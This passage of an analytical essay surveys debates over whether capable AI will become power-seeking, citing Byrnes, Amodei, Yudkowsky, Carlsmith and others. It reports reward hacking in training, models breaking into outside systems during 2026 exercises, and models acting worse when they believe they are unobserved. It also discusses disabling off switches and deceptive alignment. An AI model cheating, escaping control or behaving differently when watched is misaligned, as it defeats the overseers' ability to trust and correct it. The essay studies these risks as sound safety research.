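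In 2025, Byrnes had limited evidence for the direction of the effect. Heavy users reported that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors, but he attributed some of this to buggy training tasks that rewarded cheating, which developers would presumably fix. In his 2026 essay, he still attributes nearly all of the models' abilities to pretraining and cites three 2025 papers that play down reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A commenter objected that the share of such training keeps growing, so these papers may go out of date quickly. Byrnes had written that people should worry more about deception in language models if this training grew enough to break his rule of thumb.

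### Amodei's objection

Amodei expects very capable AI soon and thinks it will probably resemble today's language models in form. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he rejects the argument that such systems will inevitably seek power. As he describes that argument, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and so the model learns to seek power in general and does so in the real world too.

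He objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. He thinks one of its most important hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. He says Anthropic's research has instead found that models pick up a wide range of human-like motivations, or *personas*, from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects among these personas rather than installing a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model needn't work out its methods from its goal alone.

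Amodei's best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that Claude had decided it was a "bad person". Anthropic fixed the other misbehavior by changing the instructions to invite cheating. This permission should have made little difference if reward for cheating alone had taught Claude to pursue results by any means. It made a large difference, so what the cheating implied about Claude's character apparently mattered as well.

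Amodei still holds a version of the worry. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be persistent and focused, and some destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat everyone else, or have a power-hungry personality. He thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is enough to make catastrophe possible, so his argument doesn't depend on a specific story about how it would happen.

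This version needs a system that keeps working at something for a long time, but not one that scores outcomes. It also explains how Amodei can reject the old picture and still want to slow down. In January he favoured starting with transparency laws and waiting for stronger evidence before adding stronger rules. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

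### Whether the number of goals matters

Yudkowsky replied that the argument doesn't depend on a paperclip maximiser being "monomaniacal", and that writers gave it one goal to make the explanation easier. He argued that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would produce the same result, as long as none of them was a future full of people who enjoy their lives and care about one another. He put the chance of such a goal arising by luck at about zero, whether the AI has one goal or a thousand.

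He is right about the number. Suppose an AI divides its resources among 100 aims that it values equally. If none of them concerns people, people get nothing, and more aims of the same sort won't help them. If one of them does concern people, their share depends on how quickly the value of extra resources falls off:

| How the AI values resources spent on each aim | People's share if one aim in 100 is their welfare |
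|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same value | 1% |
| Each extra unit adds the same value | Nothing, unless theirs is the cheapest aim to satisfy |

A mixture of motives is reassuring if some of them are about people and the others run into diminishing returns, because one per cent of a very large amount might be plenty to live on. Amodei claims that models inherit human motivations, which would mean that the relevant aims are present from the start. Yudkowsky answers that training on human text could make good values much more likely and still leave them very unlikely. He compares it to monkeys who type with realistic letter frequencies and still never produce Shakespeare. The comparison assumes that good values are as hard to produce as a Shakespeare play, which is the point in dispute, and the fact that models already behave decently in most conversations is some evidence against it.

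The reply also doesn't address the other half of Amodei's sentence, in which he doubted that models pursue their goals in a clean, consequentialist manner. Yudkowsky's hundred-goal machine still rates every action by the outcomes it expects. People have many goals too, but unlike the machine, they also act from habit and refuse some things without working out the consequences.

In the discussion that followed, one LessWrong commenter pressed this point by contrasting two programming agents. The first asks which actions maximise the probability that the software gets written, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. The second has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, because nothing in its training made it care about that probability. A critic of Amodei answered that what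 any particular AI is like doesn't matter, because someone else could build a more powerful one without such limits. That is a good reason to worry about competition between developers, but in making this argument the critic gives up the claim that capable systems must be planners.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had attacked a caricature of people worried about AI risk. Mowshowitz thinks that even a system guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it is good to become more powerful. He also thinks that the psychological complexity of current models is a way of coping with their limitations, and that this complexity should disappear as the limitations do. The first claim depends on which virtues and rules the system has. The second is a forecast similar to Omohundro's expectation that systems will correct their own irrationalities.

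Another commenter defended Amodei against the charge of caricature but thought it wrong to call the single-minded consequentialist a hidden assumption, since Yudkowsky and others had argued for it at length. This seems fair to both sides. Their argument rested largely on theorems about preferences, which don't show that a capable system must have the kind of goal that makes it dangerous.

### Refusing instead of optimising

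Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs good long-term goals. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that the motivations that matter most are those that make an AI reject options for "rogue" behaviour, such as escaping its developers' control. These motivations concern actions, not distant outcomes. An AI that reliably refuses to go rogue would be safe even if nobody would want its idea of a perfect world fully carried out. Its reasons for refusing wouldn't have to be especially human.

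If an AI weighs disabling its off switch against its other options, a valuable enough task will always lead it to disable the switch. This doesn't happen if the AI rules out that action before comparing options. Ruling out actions doesn't have to limit an AI much, either. A person who wants to get rich and refuses to murder anyone gives up very few opportunities.

The refusal does have to be reliable. Carlsmith's condition is that the AI behaves safely on every dangerous input it actually meets, meaning every situation that gives it a chance to go rogue. Suppose a system meets 1,000 such situations and refuses independently in each:

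| Chance of refusing each time | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 1% |

Developers can improve these odds by making refusal more reliable or by giving the system fewer opportunities. Carlsmith admits his reply doesn't address every standard concern about this approach. One concern, which Barnett and Gillen raised about constraints in general, is that a system searching hard for results will find actions the rule doesn't cover. Another is that a system could follow the rule itself but build a successor that doesn't.

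### Whether anything could count against the argument

If good behaviour from current models is no evidence about later ones, it's hard to see what could count against the classic argument before it is too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers almost no empirical evidence. The three founded Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen.) Lawfare's review also calls the book's thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives.

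A defender of the book replied that asking for data is silly if a future system logically implies certain risks, and that people dismiss the data as artificial anyway whenever researchers produce it. An argument can indeed be sound before anyone tests it, but its soundness depends on its premises being true, and premises such as "training for success produces lasting goals" are empirical claims.

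The charge is fair against some versions of the argument but not others. Suppose an observer is undecided between the view that capable systems become ruthless planners and the view that they needn't. The observer sees mild behaviour from one model and then from a much more capable one.

| | Chance of mild behaviour if capable systems become ruthless | Chance of mild behaviour if they needn't | Belief in the first view afterwards |
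|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | 50% |
| Current model | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Much more capable model | 20% | 95% | 15% |

Mild behaviour in the current model hardly changes the probabilities, as the defenders say. In the later model it changes them a lot, but only because the first view implied that mildness would become rare. Someone who expects every system to seem mild until the day it can win would put 95% in both columns and stay at 50% however many mild systems they saw. Deceptive alignment makes that position coherent, but it also means that ordinary observation of behaviour can't test it.

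Byrnes is not in that position, since he says what should change and when. Several observations would help to decide between his account and Amodei's:

| Observation | Expected if Byrnes is right | Expected if Amodei is right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix faulty training tasks and keep adding reinforcement learning | Lying and cheating still creep upwards as models become more competent | They fall and stay low when developers also train the model's character |
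| Models work for months on open-ended research | They stall, or they succeed and become ruthless | They succeed and mostly keep the character they were trained to have |
| Serious misbehaviour occurs | It usually serves the model's objective | It takes many forms, including obsession, paranoia and role-play |

The evidence so far is mixed. The 2026 incidents, in which models broke into outside systems to finish an exercise, look like the ruthlessness that Byrnes expects from training on results. The lower rates of harmful action in newer models favour Amodei's view, as does the experiment in which permission to cheat prevented wider misbehaviour. Because the evidence is mixed, it also doesn't settle Salib and Goldstein's worry that training on results may undo the human-like character of language models.

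We would learn little under either account from good behaviour in a test that the model recognises. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its pre-release tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it believed it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. To fill in the middle row of the table, researchers would therefore need to monitor models in real use or find ways to check what a model believes about its situation while it works.
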